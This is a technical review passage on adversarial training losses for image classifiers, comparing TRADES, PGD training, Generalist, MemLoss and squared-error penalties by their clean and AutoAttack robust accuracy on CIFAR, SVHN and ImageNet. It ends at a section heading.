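Weight averaging helped about as much as changing the loss to TRADES. It keeps a running average of the network's weights, updated at each training step, and uses that average at test time. Averaging added 1.41 points to robust accuracy with CIFAR-10 alone and 0.73 with extra images, while TRADES added 1.11 and 1.04. The averaged network also stayed at its highest accuracy for about 25 epochs, so the exact stopping point mattered less.

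The last row of Wang and Wang's first table reports Generalist, whose final network is a running average of weights from two networks. Some of its lead over the baselines may come from this averaging, which would also help PGD training and TRADES.

### Whether the gains survive stronger attacks

A training loss can make a network look robust by making the test attack fail. A sign of this is a large drop in accuracy from ordinary PGD to AutoAttack. In Wang and Wang's ResNet-18 results, accuracy fell from 20-step PGD to AutoAttack by 3.9 points for PGD training, 4.5 for half-half mixing, 5.3 for TRADES at β = 1 and 6.1 for TRADES at β = 6. The results for AutoAttack's component attacks show where the larger drop for TRADES came from.

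| Attack | PGD training | TRADES, β = 6 | Lead of TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 48.29 | 54.25 | 5.96 |
| AutoPGD, cross-entropy | 47.47 | 53.47 | 6.00 |
| AutoPGD, logit ratio | 48.57 | 50.89 | 2.32 |
| AutoPGD, targeted | 45.14 | 48.23 | 3.09 |
| FAB | 46.17 | 48.53 | 2.36 |
| Square Attack | 54.21 | 55.75 | 1.54 |
| AutoAttack | 44.37 | 48.20 | 3.83 |

TRADES kept its lead of about six points when AutoPGD, which searches better than PGD, maximised the cross-entropy. The lead fell to between two and three points when AutoPGD maximised a ratio of logit differences instead. The TRADES network was therefore better protected against attacks that maximise cross-entropy than against attacks that directly target the classification decision. Under AutoAttack, it kept about two-thirds of the lead it had under PGD.

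This pattern does not hold for larger networks. On Wang and Wang's WideResNet, the drop from PGD to AutoAttack was 2.9 points for PGD training and 2.4 for TRADES at β = 6, so the lead of TRADES grew slightly. On the WideResNet-34-10 in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, with the higher weight decay and batch averages, the drop from ten-step PGD was 4.4 points for PGD training and 3.6 for TRADES. PGD therefore doesn't systematically overstate the robustness of TRADES more than that of PGD training.

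A weak attack can also hide a gain. When Gowal and colleagues tested their networks with 40-step PGD on the margin, PGD training and TRADES had almost the same accuracy, at 53.87% and 53.85%. TRADES led only under the stronger combination of attacks. Squared error improved PGD training by 1.02 points under AutoAttack, close to its gain of 0.99 points under ten-step PGD.

Some variants do produce misleading results. Training PGD against the margin gave the highest accuracy of the PGD-trained networks under the margin attack, 61.53% with extra images, but only 55.18% under the stronger tests. Gowal and colleagues attribute the drop to gradient masking, where a network's gradients stop pointing towards successful perturbations. The TRADES loss reduced the drop from 6.35 points to 3.55. A very large network trained using MART and extra images had a larger drop, from 71.08% under 20-step PGD to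 60.63% under the stronger tests.

Weakening the training attack can also reduce robustness by more than a PGD evaluation shows. Friendly adversarial training, a variant of PGD training, stops the attack early so that the model trains on weaker adversarial examples. For three versions of it on ResNet-18, *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* reports clean accuracy gains of 3.2 to 4.0 points. Robust accuracy fell by at most 0.9 points under ten-step PGD but by 1.9 to 2.6 points under AutoAttack.

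Friendly training may still be a better compromise than mixing in natural images. In Wang and Wang's ResNet-18 experiment, it had 87.72% clean accuracy and 43.14% accuracy under AutoAttack. Half-half mixing had nearly the same clean accuracy, 87.84%, but only 40.06% under AutoAttack.

Training with one-step attacks can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under multi-step attacks collapses to nearly zero within a few epochs while accuracy under FGSM rises and may exceed clean accuracy. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) took a network that had failed this way after training at a fixed perturbation size and tested it against FGSM at many other sizes. Its accuracy fell sharply at some smaller sizes, such as 2/255, and stayed high at others, such as 6/255. The network had learned to resist perturbations of particular sizes instead of the whole permitted set.

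Randomising the starting point of the attack can prevent this collapse. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* reports two faster forms of PGD training that avoided it on a WideResNet-34-10. FastAT, which takes one step from a random start, reached 82.93% clean accuracy and 44.06% under AutoAttack. FreeAT, which reuses each gradient for both the attack and the weight update, reached 88.17% and 45.66%. Ordinary PGD training reached 86.07% and 52.19%. All three methods minimise the same adversarial loss, but their accuracy under AutoAttack differs by up to eight points. The attack is not the only difference between them, because FastAT and FreeAT also trained for far fewer epochs.

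Adversarial logit pairing did worse than TRADES under re-evaluation. Gowal and colleagues list it among the defences that stronger attacks broke, citing re-evaluations that include one by Engstrom and colleagues from 2018. "Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks" also describes this weakness. Only the penalty on probabilities, not the similar one on logits, has kept a clear gain in robustness under tests as strong as AutoAttack.

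## Accuracy and robustness as the weight varies

In a sweep, an experimenter trains the same network several times, changing only β, to trace the frontier of one loss. The curve shows how much robustness the network gains for each point of clean accuracy it loses. This ratio is called the exchange rate below.

### Why the curves start steep and flatten

Let $N$ be the average natural loss on the training images and $R$ the average robustness penalty. Suppose one network minimises $N + \beta_0 R$ and reaches the values $N_0$ and $R_0$, while a second minimises the loss with a larger weight $\beta_1$ and reaches $N_1$ and $R_1$. Each network is the best possible at its own weight, so

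$$N_0+\beta_0R_0 \le N_1+\beta_0R_1, \qquad N_1+\beta_1R_1 \le N_0+\beta_1R_0$$

Rearranging the two inequalities gives

$$\beta_0(R_0-R_1) \;\le\; N_1-N_0 \;\le\; \beta_1(R_0-R_1)$$

Raising β from $\beta_0$ to $\beta_1$ therefore never increases the penalty and never reduces the natural loss. For each unit the penalty falls, the natural loss rises by between $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ units, so the same reduction in the penalty raises the natural loss more when β is larger. The rise per unit is at most 0.2 when β goes from 0.1 to 0.2, and at least 5 when β goes from 5 to 6.

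For the difference penalty, it is easier to work with the adversarial loss $A$ directly. Dividing $(1-\beta)N + \beta A$ by $1-\beta$ gives

$$N + \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,A$$

so the price of a unit of adversarial loss is 1 at β = 1/2, 4 at β = 0.8 and 19 at β = 0.95. At β = 1 there is no limit. PGD training accepts any rise in natural loss in return for the smallest fall in adversarial loss. If both losses are smooth near the minimum, moving slightly away from it barely raises the adversarial loss, so a β just below 1 should recover some natural loss almost for free.

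These results hold for exact minimisers and for losses on the training set. Test accuracy can follow a different trend because training is inexact, networks overfit, and a lower loss doesn't always mean fewer errors.

### The difference penalty from 0 to 1

Standard training, half-half mixing and PGD training correspond to β = 0, 1/2 and 1 in one sweep of β. Wang and Wang trained models with all three on CIFAR-10 and, using ResNet-18, on CIFAR-100. A later paper on the same method adds results for half-half mixing and PGD training with a WideResNet on CIFAR-100. The table shows how many percentage points clean accuracy fell and accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 rose with each step.

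| Dataset and network | Step in β | Clean lost | Robust gained | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0 to 1/2 | 5.20 | 40.06 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1/2 to 1 | 3.52 | 4.31 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-32-10 | 0 to 1/2 | 4.03 | 44.81 | 11.1 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-32-10 | 1/2 to 1 | 1.95 | 1.30 | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0 to 1/2 | 4.90 | 19.17 | 3.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 1/2 to 1 | 0.74 | at most 2.81 | at most 3.8 |
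| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-32-10 | 1/2 to 1 | 6.01 | 2.66 | 0.4 |

(The "at most" entries replace the published AutoAttack figure for PGD training, which is inconsistent, with the network's accuracy under targeted AutoPGD.)

On CIFAR-10, raising the weight from 0 to 1/2 provides at least 90% of the robustness. Raising it from 1/2 to 1 gains much less robustness for each point of natural accuracy lost, as the trade-off argument predicts. On CIFAR-100, this second step gains a lot of robustness relative to the accuracy lost on ResNet-18, but little on the WideResNet. Each result comes from a single network, and the CIFAR-100 training recipe looks weak, since ordinary training reached only 65.74% accuracy on ResNet-18. Even so, a trainer can't assume that half-half mixing will lose the same amount of robustness on a new network.

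Three points are too few to tell whether β = 0.1 already gives most of the robustness found at 1/2, or how much clean accuracy a value such as 0.9 would recover. Xue and colleagues tested more finely spaced mixture weights, but their attacks were probably too weak to give reliable robust accuracies.

*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) varies a related trade-off weight, also called β, for networks trained against several kinds of attack at once. Raising β increased average robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 the gains in robustness levelled off beyond β = 8/9, and the paper recommends that value for both CIFAR datasets. On SVHN, a larger β could still improve robustness with little effect on clean accuracy. The recommendation does not apply to the mixture of two losses, because this β belongs to a different training objective.

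Training one weight-conditioned network takes less compute than training a separate network for each weight. The network receives the weight as an extra input, and the weight varies from batch to batch during training, so the network can later run at any setting. The adjustable network of Kundu and colleagues has the same purpose, but its training loss always weighs natural and attacked images equally. The curve it produces as a user adjusts it therefore does not show the effect of varying β in the loss. A conditioned network also may not match separately trained ones, because the same parameters have to serve every setting.

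### TRADES from 0.1 to 5

The original TRADES experiments include a sweep over ten weights on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. For CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 was trained for 100 epochs and tested with 20-step PGD at radius 0.031. For MNIST, a small convolutional network was tested with 40-step PGD at radius 0.1. The table gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy, in percent. The last column is the exchange rate on CIFAR-10 relative to the row above.

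| β | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.41 / 91.09 | 91.31 / 26.53 | |
| 0.2 | 99.38 / 92.18 | 89.56 / 37.71 | 6.4 |
| 0.4 | 99.35 / 93.21 | 87.91 / 41.50 | 2.3 |
| 0.6 | 99.33 / 93.87 | 87.50 / 43.37 | 4.6 |
| 0.8 | 99.31 / 94.32 | 87.11 / 44.17 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 99.28 / 94.75 | 87.01 / 44.68 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 99.29 / 95.45 | 85.22 / 48.22 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 99.24 / 95.57 | 83.82 / 49.67 | 1.0 |
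| 4 | 99.16 / 95.65 | 82.90 / 50.25 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 99.16 / 95.65 | 81.72 / 50.64 | 0.3 |

The CIFAR-10 curve is steepest at the start, where doubling β from 0.1 to 0.2 added 11 points of robust accuracy. Results were also least stable there, with a standard deviation of 1.17 points at β = 0.1 and less than 0.4 points at β = 0.4 and above. Between β = 0.4 and 1, the robust accuracy gained per point of clean accuracy lost varies erratically. This is probably noise, because those steps change clean accuracy by less than half a point and its standard deviation is up to 0.29. From β = 1 upwards the ratio falls steadily, reaching a third of a point of robust accuracy per point of clean accuracy at the last step.

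On MNIST, the choice of the weight β hardly matters. Raising it across the whole sweep lowered clean accuracy by a quarter of a point, and robustness stopped rising at about β = 3. The digits are so easy to separate that a trainer can choose a large weight.

The main TRADES experiments then used β = 1 and β = 6. β = 6 became the default in later work, although the sweep had stopped at 5, where the curve was already nearly flat. Some recent papers still use it. In 2026, for example, Teymourian and colleagues set β = 6 in all their experiments, citing the recommendation for CIFAR-10. This value is reasonable if the aim is the highest robust accuracy, but it makes TRADES a poor baseline for a new method claimed to give high clean accuracy, because a smaller β would have raised the clean accuracy of TRADES too.

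Network size alone does not determine how much robust accuracy is gained for each point of clean accuracy lost. In the original experiments, the larger network gained more. Raising β from 1 to 6 on WideResNet-34-10 lowered clean accuracy from 88.64% to 84.92% and raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 49.14% to 56.61%, a gain of about two points per point lost. Raising β from 1 to 5 on ResNet-18 gained only 1.1 points per point lost. Wang and Wang found the opposite under AutoAttack, where raising β from 1 to 6 gained 2.0 points per point lost on ResNet-18 and 1.1 on the WideResNet.

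### Squared error with generated images

Pang and colleagues varied β for the squared-error version of TRADES, using a much stronger training setup. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 for 400 epochs on the original images plus one million images from a generative model, and averaged the network's weights during training. The table gives means and standard deviations in percent, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack at 8/255.

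| Dataset | β | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 89.28 ± 0.15 | 60.13 ± 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 88.60 ± 0.13 | 60.89 ± 0.09 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 87.89 ± 0.19 | 61.11 ± 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 87.19 ± 0.20 | 61.05 ± 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 86.64 ± 0.13 | 60.78 ± 0.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3 | 63.12 ± 0.37 | 31.01 ± 0.09 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 61.94 ± 0.13 | 31.21 ± 0.12 |

Across the CIFAR-10 sweep, clean accuracy changed by 2.64 points and robust accuracy by less than one. Raising β from 2 to 3 gained 1.1 points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost. Raising it from 3 to 4 gained only 0.3 points, and raising it further gained none. The usual default, β = 6, is not on the Pareto frontier in this sweep, because its network is two points less accurate on clean images than the one at β = 3 and no more robust.

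If training minimised the loss exactly, a larger β couldn't increase the penalty on the training images. The lack of any gain in robustness beyond β = 4 must therefore come from a gap between training and test images, from imperfect training, or from the difference between the penalty and the error count. Pang and colleagues didn't test which of these was responsible.

Pang and colleagues link the flat curve to the large network and the generated data, so it may not be a merit of squared error. They varied the weight only for squared error in this setting. In the original experiments, the KL curve was also nearly flat by β = 5, even with a small network and no extra images, so part of the flattening is common to both penalties.

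Results on their larger networks suggest that the trade-off from raising the weight from 3 to 4 depends on the dataset. On a WideResNet-70-16, the increase lowered clean accuracy by 0.44 points and raised robustness by 0.39 points on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.57 and 0.60 points on CIFAR-100.

### Ranking penalties from their curves

A fair ranking of two penalties compares their robust accuracy at the same clean accuracy. The original TRADES sweep and the squared-error sweep used different networks, training recipes, amounts of data and final attacks, so comparing their curves would not show which penalty is better.

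Wang and Wang tested three weights for the difference penalty and two for TRADES. On ResNet-18, half-half mixing and TRADES with β = 1 had nearly the same robust accuracy, at a clean accuracy of about 87.9%. PGD training reached 84.32% clean accuracy and 44.37% robust accuracy. Linear interpolation between the two TRADES networks gives 47.4% robust accuracy at the same clean accuracy, so TRADES does better towards the robust end of the range.

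However, that three-point lead was measured against their weak PGD baseline. In the better-tuned networks of *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, switching from PGD training to TRADES lost about one point of clean accuracy for each point of robustness gained. The original TRADES curve has the same ratio between β = 2 and β = 3. With a good training recipe, switching to TRADES may do little more than move a network along a trade-off curve that both methods share.

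A proper test would not take much computing time on a small network. Wang and Wang trained a ResNet-18 with TRADES in 414 minutes on one RTX 3090 graphics card. At that speed, testing two penalties at five weights each, with three runs per weight, would take about 207 hours, or less than nine days.

### Generalist: two learners and one average

Several methods claim points that no choice of β would reach. Generalist drops the combined loss altogether. It trains two networks of the same architecture side by side, one on natural images and one on images attacked with PGD, both with ordinary cross-entropy. A third set of weights, the global learner, follows a running average of the two:

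$$\theta_g \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_g + 0.001\,\big(\gamma\,\theta_r + (1-\gamma)\,\theta_n\big)$$

Here $\theta_r$ are the weights of the robust learner, $\theta_n$ those of the natural learner and γ the mixing ratio. Training proceeds in two phases:

1. For the first 75 epochs the learners train independently, and the global learner only averages.
2. After that, every five epochs, both learners restart from the global weights and continue on their own task.

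In the best configuration, γ stays at 1 until epoch 80 and then falls linearly to 0 at epoch 120. The global learner therefore starts as an average of the robust learner and later follows the natural learner. It is the only network used at test time, so the final model is no larger than the baselines.

The method is closer to half-half mixing than it looks. Suppose both learners start from weights $\theta$, take one plain gradient step with learning rates $\tau_r$ and $\tau_n$, and are merged at once. With $g_a$ and $g_c$ as the gradients of the adversarial and natural losses, the result is

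$$\theta - \gamma\tau_r\,g_a - (1-\gamma)\tau_n\,g_c$$

which is a step on the difference penalty with

$$\beta = \frac{\gamma\tau_r}{\gamma\tau_r + (1-\gamma)\tau_n}$$

When the learning rates are equal, β equals γ. Wang and Wang trained ResNet-18 with learning rates of 0.01 for the robust learner and 0.1 for the natural one, so γ = 0.5 corresponds to β ≈ 0.09. Generalist differs from a mixture with a changing β in that its learners train separately for many steps before they merge, and each can have its own learning rate and optimizer.

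The theorem bounds the expected loss of the global learner by that of any fixed network, plus a term that shrinks as each learner gets better at its own task. The proof requires losses that are convex in the weights, which means that the loss at an average of several weight vectors is at most the average of their losses. Neural networks do not satisfy this condition, and averaging two networks whose weights are far apart can give a useless one. The regular restarts probably matter because they keep the learners close together.

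### How far Generalist lies above the TRADES curve

On ResNet-18, Generalist reached 89.09% clean accuracy and 46.07% accuracy under AutoAttack. TRADES at β = 6 scored two points higher under AutoAttack but more than five points lower on clean accuracy. Wang and Wang argue that changing β would not give TRADES a better trade-off, because when it is tuned to reach 89% clean accuracy, its accuracy under AutoPGD falls to about 30%.

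The network behind this claim had 89.91% clean accuracy, 34.25% under 100-step PGD and 30.20% under AutoPGD. Its clean accuracy is almost a point higher than Generalist's, in a range where TRADES loses robustness quickly as clean accuracy rises, so the comparison exaggerates the gap. TRADES at β = 1 had 87.88% clean accuracy and 45.60% under the same PGD attack. Linear interpolation between the two networks gives about 38.8% robust accuracy at Generalist's clean accuracy. The original TRADES sweep, from a different laboratory and with 20-step PGD, also gives 38.8% at that clean accuracy.

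Generalist has 50.0% accuracy under 100-step PGD, so the gap at equal clean accuracy is about 11 points instead of 16. That is still far more than noise or slightly mismatched weights could explain.

Part of the gap could come from Wang and Wang's rule of keeping the checkpoint with the best compromise between the two accuracies. Generalist moves from a mostly robust network towards a mostly natural one as γ falls from 1 to 0 over the last 40 epochs, so choosing a checkpoint can also mean choosing the best balance. A TRADES run uses a single β and offers no such range. Generalist's built-in weight averaging may also contribute.

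Generalist also received more tuning. Wang and Wang tried several schedules for γ, merging intervals from 1 to 15 epochs, two optimizers and a grid of learning rates. Their main comparison includes TRADES only at β = 1 and 6, plus the one network near 90%, whose weight they don't state. The natural learner's learning rate worked much like a trade-off weight. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 gave 88.40% clean accuracy and 48.03% under AutoAttack. This nearly matches the robustness of TRADES at β = 6, with 4.5 points more clean accuracy.

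The mixtures in Wang and Wang's comparison keep β fixed. A direct control would be the ordinary mixture of natural and adversarial loss, with weight averaging and a β that falls from 1 to 0 on Generalist's schedule. Without that control, the results support Generalist as a whole but don't show that the improvement comes from training two separate networks.

Generalist's advantage is smaller on easier datasets. Over five runs on SVHN, Generalist reached 94.11% clean accuracy and 45.41% under AutoAttack, compared with 93.10% and 45.52% for TRADES. On MNIST at a perturbation size of 0.3, the two methods differed by less than 0.2 points on both measures.

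### Generalist++ and its baselines

*Generalist++*, a 2025 paper by Wang, Wang and three co-authors, extends the method so that it can include a third learner, trained on perturbations limited by Euclidean distance. The CIFAR-10 results for the original two-learner method are unchanged. New tests on ImageNet use perturbations of 4/255 and three steps of PGD during training.

| Network | Method | Clean | AutoAttack |
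|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | PGD training | 64.02 | 34.96 |
| ResNet-50 | Generalist | 65.48 | 35.88 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | PGD training | 68.46 | 38.14 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | Generalist | 68.92 | 39.60 |

Generalist has the higher accuracy in all four comparisons, but by at most 1.5 points, far less than on CIFAR-10. The test used 5,000 images, so each accuracy has a sampling error of about 0.7 points. The ImageNet comparison includes no TRADES network.

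The CIFAR tables in *Generalist++* list TRADES only at β = 1. This choice is understandable because the paper groups TRADES with methods for improving natural accuracy, but it leaves out the one baseline that was more robust than Generalist on ResNet-18. A reader of the newer table would conclude that Generalist leads TRADES by more than five points both under AutoAttack and on clean images.

The squared-error baseline's results are harder to accept. *Generalist++* reports 87.72% clean accuracy and only 32.70% under AutoAttack on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, whereas Pang and colleagues reported about 83.5% and 49.4% for the same architecture with squared-error TRADES. A smaller β could explain a shift toward clean accuracy, but losing almost 17 points of robustness for four points of clean accuracy is much worse than anything in Pang and colleagues' sweep. On CIFAR-100, the baseline's clean accuracy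 is 44.27%, about 16 points below PGD training. Either the weight or the recipe was badly matched to the loss, so the table can't be used to rank squared error against the other penalties.

### MemLoss: reusing old attacks

*MemLoss* (Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2025) adds a second penalty to TRADES because the network may become vulnerable again during training to attacks it had already learned to resist. In a small two-dimensional example, the decision boundary adapted to the newest attacked points and misclassified some from the previous epoch. The method therefore stores each image's attacked version for one epoch and reuses it.

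Let $q$ be the prediction on the new attacked image and $q^{\mathrm{old}}$ the current network's prediction on the stored one. The loss is

$$-\log p_y + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) + \beta'\,(1-q^{\mathrm{old}}_y)\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q^{\mathrm{old}})$$

The factor $1-q^{\mathrm{old}}_y$ gives the new term more weight on stored images that still fool the network. In the main experiments β is 5 and β′ is 2, so if the network gives the true class of a stored image a probability of 0.4, the added penalty has a weight of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. Reusing old images avoids a second attack, though the network still has to process them. Storing images from several past epochs worked less well than storing them from one.

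Mahdi and colleagues also combined the new term with helper-based adversarial training (HAT), which is meant to avoid unnecessarily wide margins around the decision boundary. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, in percent, for 18-layer residual networks.

| Dataset | PGD training | TRADES | TRADES with MemLoss | HAT | HAT with MemLoss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
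| CIFAR-10 | 84.16 / 45.83 | 82.85 / 48.84 | 83.08 / 49.79 | 84.35 / 47.41 | 85.51 / 49.24 |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.94 / 21.04 | 54.26 / 21.98 | 56.81 / 24.24 | 55.99 / 21.74 | 59.84 / 22.76 |
| SVHN | 92.23 / 41.76 | 90.49 / 49.65 | 90.10 / 51.58 | 91.79 / 51.13 | 91.40 / 51.71 |

On both CIFAR datasets, the added term improved clean and robust accuracy together, which changing β could not normally do. On SVHN, it lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 points in each case. The CIFAR-10 gains over TRADES are modest, at 0.23 and 0.95 points, but the TRADES baseline is sound. Its robust accuracy is close to what Wang and Wang (48.20%) and Pang and colleagues (49.14%) reported for the same architecture.

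Mahdi and colleagues varied β from 1.5 to 4 for plain TRADES and from 2.5 to 5 for the version with MemLoss, holding β′ at 2. At similar clean accuracies, the MemLoss curve stayed above the TRADES curve. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of two default settings, because it addresses the possibility that TRADES did worse only because its weight was badly chosen.

They were less careful with other perturbations. At 12/255, they compared TRADES at β = 6 with MemLoss at β = 2.5, and MemLoss led by 2.99 points on clean images and 0.33 under attack. For perturbations limited by Euclidean distance, they used β = 5 for TRADES and β = 3 for MemLoss, which led by 1.43 points on clean images and 0.15 under attack. Much of the lead in clean accuracy in these two tests could come from the smaller β, and the leads in robustness are small enough to be due to chance.

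As in the Generalist experiments, they selected checkpoints on the test set using 20-step PGD, which inflates all the robust accuracies somewhat. The advantage does not seem to depend on a weak attack, however. On CIFAR-10, MemLoss led TRADES by 1.25 points under 40-step PGD with five restarts and by 0.95 points under AutoAttack. For one MemLoss network, raising the PGD steps from 40 to 1,000 lowered robust accuracy by only 0.13 points.

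### Separate classes for attacked images

The losses so far all train a network to give attacked and unmodified images of a cat the same label. Levi and Kontorovich (2023), in *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training*, give them different labels. They double the number of classes, so that CIFAR-10 has ten natural classes and ten adversarial ones. They use PGD to push each training image toward a randomly chosen wrong class, then give the attacked image the adversarial version of its true label. The network trains on natural and attacked images together with ordinary cross-entropy.

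Levi and Kontorovich use half-half mixing but give the adversarial images of each class their own label. They attribute much of the loss in clean accuracy to requiring natural and adversarial images of a class to lie inside one decision boundary, and the new labels remove that requirement. At test time, they predict the class whose natural or adversarial version has the highest probability, so an attack that only changes "cat" to "adversarial cat" doesn't cause an error.

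Taking the higher of a label's natural and adversarial probabilities can give a different prediction from adding them. If a network assigns 0.30 to cat, 0.33 to adversarial cat, 0.35 to dog and 0.02 to adversarial dog, taking the higher probability gives "dog", although the two cat classes total 0.63.

Their theoretical argument uses the VC dimension $V$, a measure of how complicated a family of classifiers is. With $k$ classes, $n$ training examples and a failure probability δ, the gap between training and test error is at most a constant times

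$$\sqrt{\frac{V+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

Suppose each class is split into two parts, and each part needs half the complexity. Then $V$ becomes $V/2$ and $k$ becomes $2k$. For $V = 1000$, $k = 10$ and δ = 0.05, the bound falls by about 29%, because the number of classes enters only through a logarithm. Levi and Kontorovich show that some families of classifiers, such as unions of two half-spaces, behave like this. They call this a plausibility argument, and it does not establish that attacked photographs form simpler classes of their own.

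On CIFAR-10, the method reached 95.01% clean accuracy, higher than any TRADES network in the original sweep, where even β = 0.1 gave 91.31%. Levi and Kontorovich say they aim for a significant level of robustness with almost no loss of clean accuracy, and do not try to match the most robust networks. The right baseline is therefore a TRADES network on the steep part of the curve, at a weight well below 1, rather than one at β = 6.

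## Which losses are used with large models and extra data

The most robust CIFAR-10 networks train on millions of images from a generative model that learned from the 50,000 originals. Rebuffi and colleagues' *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) uses TRADES with one million generated images. Pang and colleagues tested squared error by substituting it for the KL divergence in this training pipeline.

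### Squared error with a million generated images

With a WideResNet-28-10, Rebuffi and colleagues' network had 85.97% clean accuracy and 60.73% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the best squared-error network at β = 4 had 88.10% and 61.51%. Pang and colleagues also cut the batch size from 1,024 images to 512 and the training time from 800 epochs to 400. They expected larger batches and longer training to improve their results, so these cuts probably lowered the squared-error network's accuracy.

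The smaller β probably helped squared error. At β = 6, squared error was only 0.7 points more accurate than the baseline on clean images and about equally robust. Pang and colleagues did not run the KL version at lower weights, so their comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the new penalty and how much from the smaller β.

The choice of baseline also matters. Pang and colleagues did not use CutMix, an augmentation that pastes a patch of one training image into another, so they compared their networks with versions trained without it. Rebuffi and colleagues also published networks trained with CutMix, and most of these were better. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, in percent.

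| Dataset and network | KL, no CutMix | KL, CutMix | Squared error, β = 4, no CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 85.97 / 60.73 | 87.33 / 60.73 | 88.10 / 61.51 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 86.94 / 63.58 | 88.54 / 64.20 | 88.57 / 63.74 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 59.18 / 30.81 | 62.41 / 32.06 | 62.08 / 31.40 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 60.46 / 33.49 | 63.56 / 34.64 | 63.99 / 33.65 |

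Squared error had clean accuracy 1.6 to 3.5 points higher and robustness 0.2 to 0.8 points higher than the networks without CutMix. It was 0.5 to 1.0 points less robust than the networks with CutMix in three of the four rows, and its clean accuracy was within half a point of theirs. Changing the augmentation thus had about as large an effect as changing the penalty.

### Better images and a second sweep of β

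Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) kept almost the same pipeline in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* but used a newer generative model. Both the older and newer models are diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image over many small steps. FID, the usual measure of their quality, is a statistical distance between generated and real images, so lower is better. The older model had an FID of 3.28 on CIFAR-10, and the newer one had 1.82.

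A WideResNet-28-10 trained on the new images, with the batch size (1,024) and number of epochs (800) that Rebuffi and colleagues used, reached 91.43% clean accuracy and 63.96% under AutoAttack. These results are 4.1 and 3.2 points higher than those of the CutMix network with the older images. Other details differ slightly, but the gain is much larger than any from squared error.

Tianyu Pang, who had proposed squared error a year earlier, was one of the new paper's two lead authors. The paper nevertheless describes its loss simply as TRADES, with β = 5 for both CIFAR datasets, 6 for SVHN and 8 for TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. It contains no comparison with squared error or PGD training, but it includes tests of different β values on CIFAR-10, with a WideResNet-28-10 and one million generated images.

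| β | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.46 | 62.32 |
| 3 | 91.83 | 63.03 |
| 4 | 91.30 | 63.11 |
| 5 | 91.12 | 63.35 |
| 6 | 90.77 | 63.23 |
| 7 | 90.39 | 63.29 |
| 8 | 90.25 | 63.19 |

Robustness is highest at β = 5, but it varies by no more than 0.24 points across the values from 4 to 8. Five runs at β = 5 had a standard deviation of 0.12 points, so the peak may be noise. Clean accuracy falls steadily as β increases. Using β = 3 instead of 5 would raise clean accuracy by 0.7 points and lower robustness by 0.3 points.

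The sweep also shows that a flat curve like the one Pang and colleagues found is not specific to squared error, which helps to separate the effect of the penalty from that of the data. Both sweeps used the same network size, number of images, batch size and number of epochs. Raising β from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy by 1.69 points with TRADES and by 2.64 points with squared error, while robustness rose by 0.91 and 0.65 points. TRADES did better on both measures, but this does not make it the better loss, because the same β does not mean the same balance for the two penalties and the generated images differed.

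### What the other settings contributed

Wang and colleagues varied many other settings one at a time. The table shows their effects on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. All rows except the second are for a WideResNet-28-10.

| Change | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| One million generated images instead of none | +6.58 | +8.98 |
| WideResNet-70-16 instead of WideResNet-28-10 | +0.86 | +2.19 |
| 2,400 epochs instead of 400, with 20 million images | +1.31 | +3.62 |
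| Batches of 2,048 instead of 128, with 5 million images | +0.86 | +1.60 |
| 50 million images instead of one million, at 400 epochs | +0.11 | +1.18 |
| Label smoothing of 0.1 instead of none | +0.72 | +0.52 |
| β = 5 instead of 2 | −1.34 | +1.03 |

The first row shows the largest effect, and it required no extra training time because Wang and colleagues count 50,000 images as one epoch however many they have generated. With one million generated images, each epoch uses 15,000 original images and 35,000 generated ones. The only extra work is making the images. Here they made five million and kept the 20% in each class that an ordinary classifier scored highest.

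Generated images also removed robust overfitting. Without them, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 54.37% at the best checkpoint to 45.29% at the end of training. With 500,000 or more generated images, the gap was less than 0.2 points, so early stopping hardly matters and longer training helps rather than hurts. Generated images therefore remove one of the main confounders in small-scale comparisons of losses.

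Image quality also had a large effect. Cutting the diffusion model's steps from 20 to 5 raised the FID to 35.54 and lowered robust accuracy to about 57%, with the same number of images and the same training loss.

The best network was a WideResNet-70-16 trained for 2,000 epochs with 50 million generated images. It reached 93.25% clean accuracy and 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, and 75.22% and 42.67% on CIFAR-100.

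### A modified penalty with 20 million images

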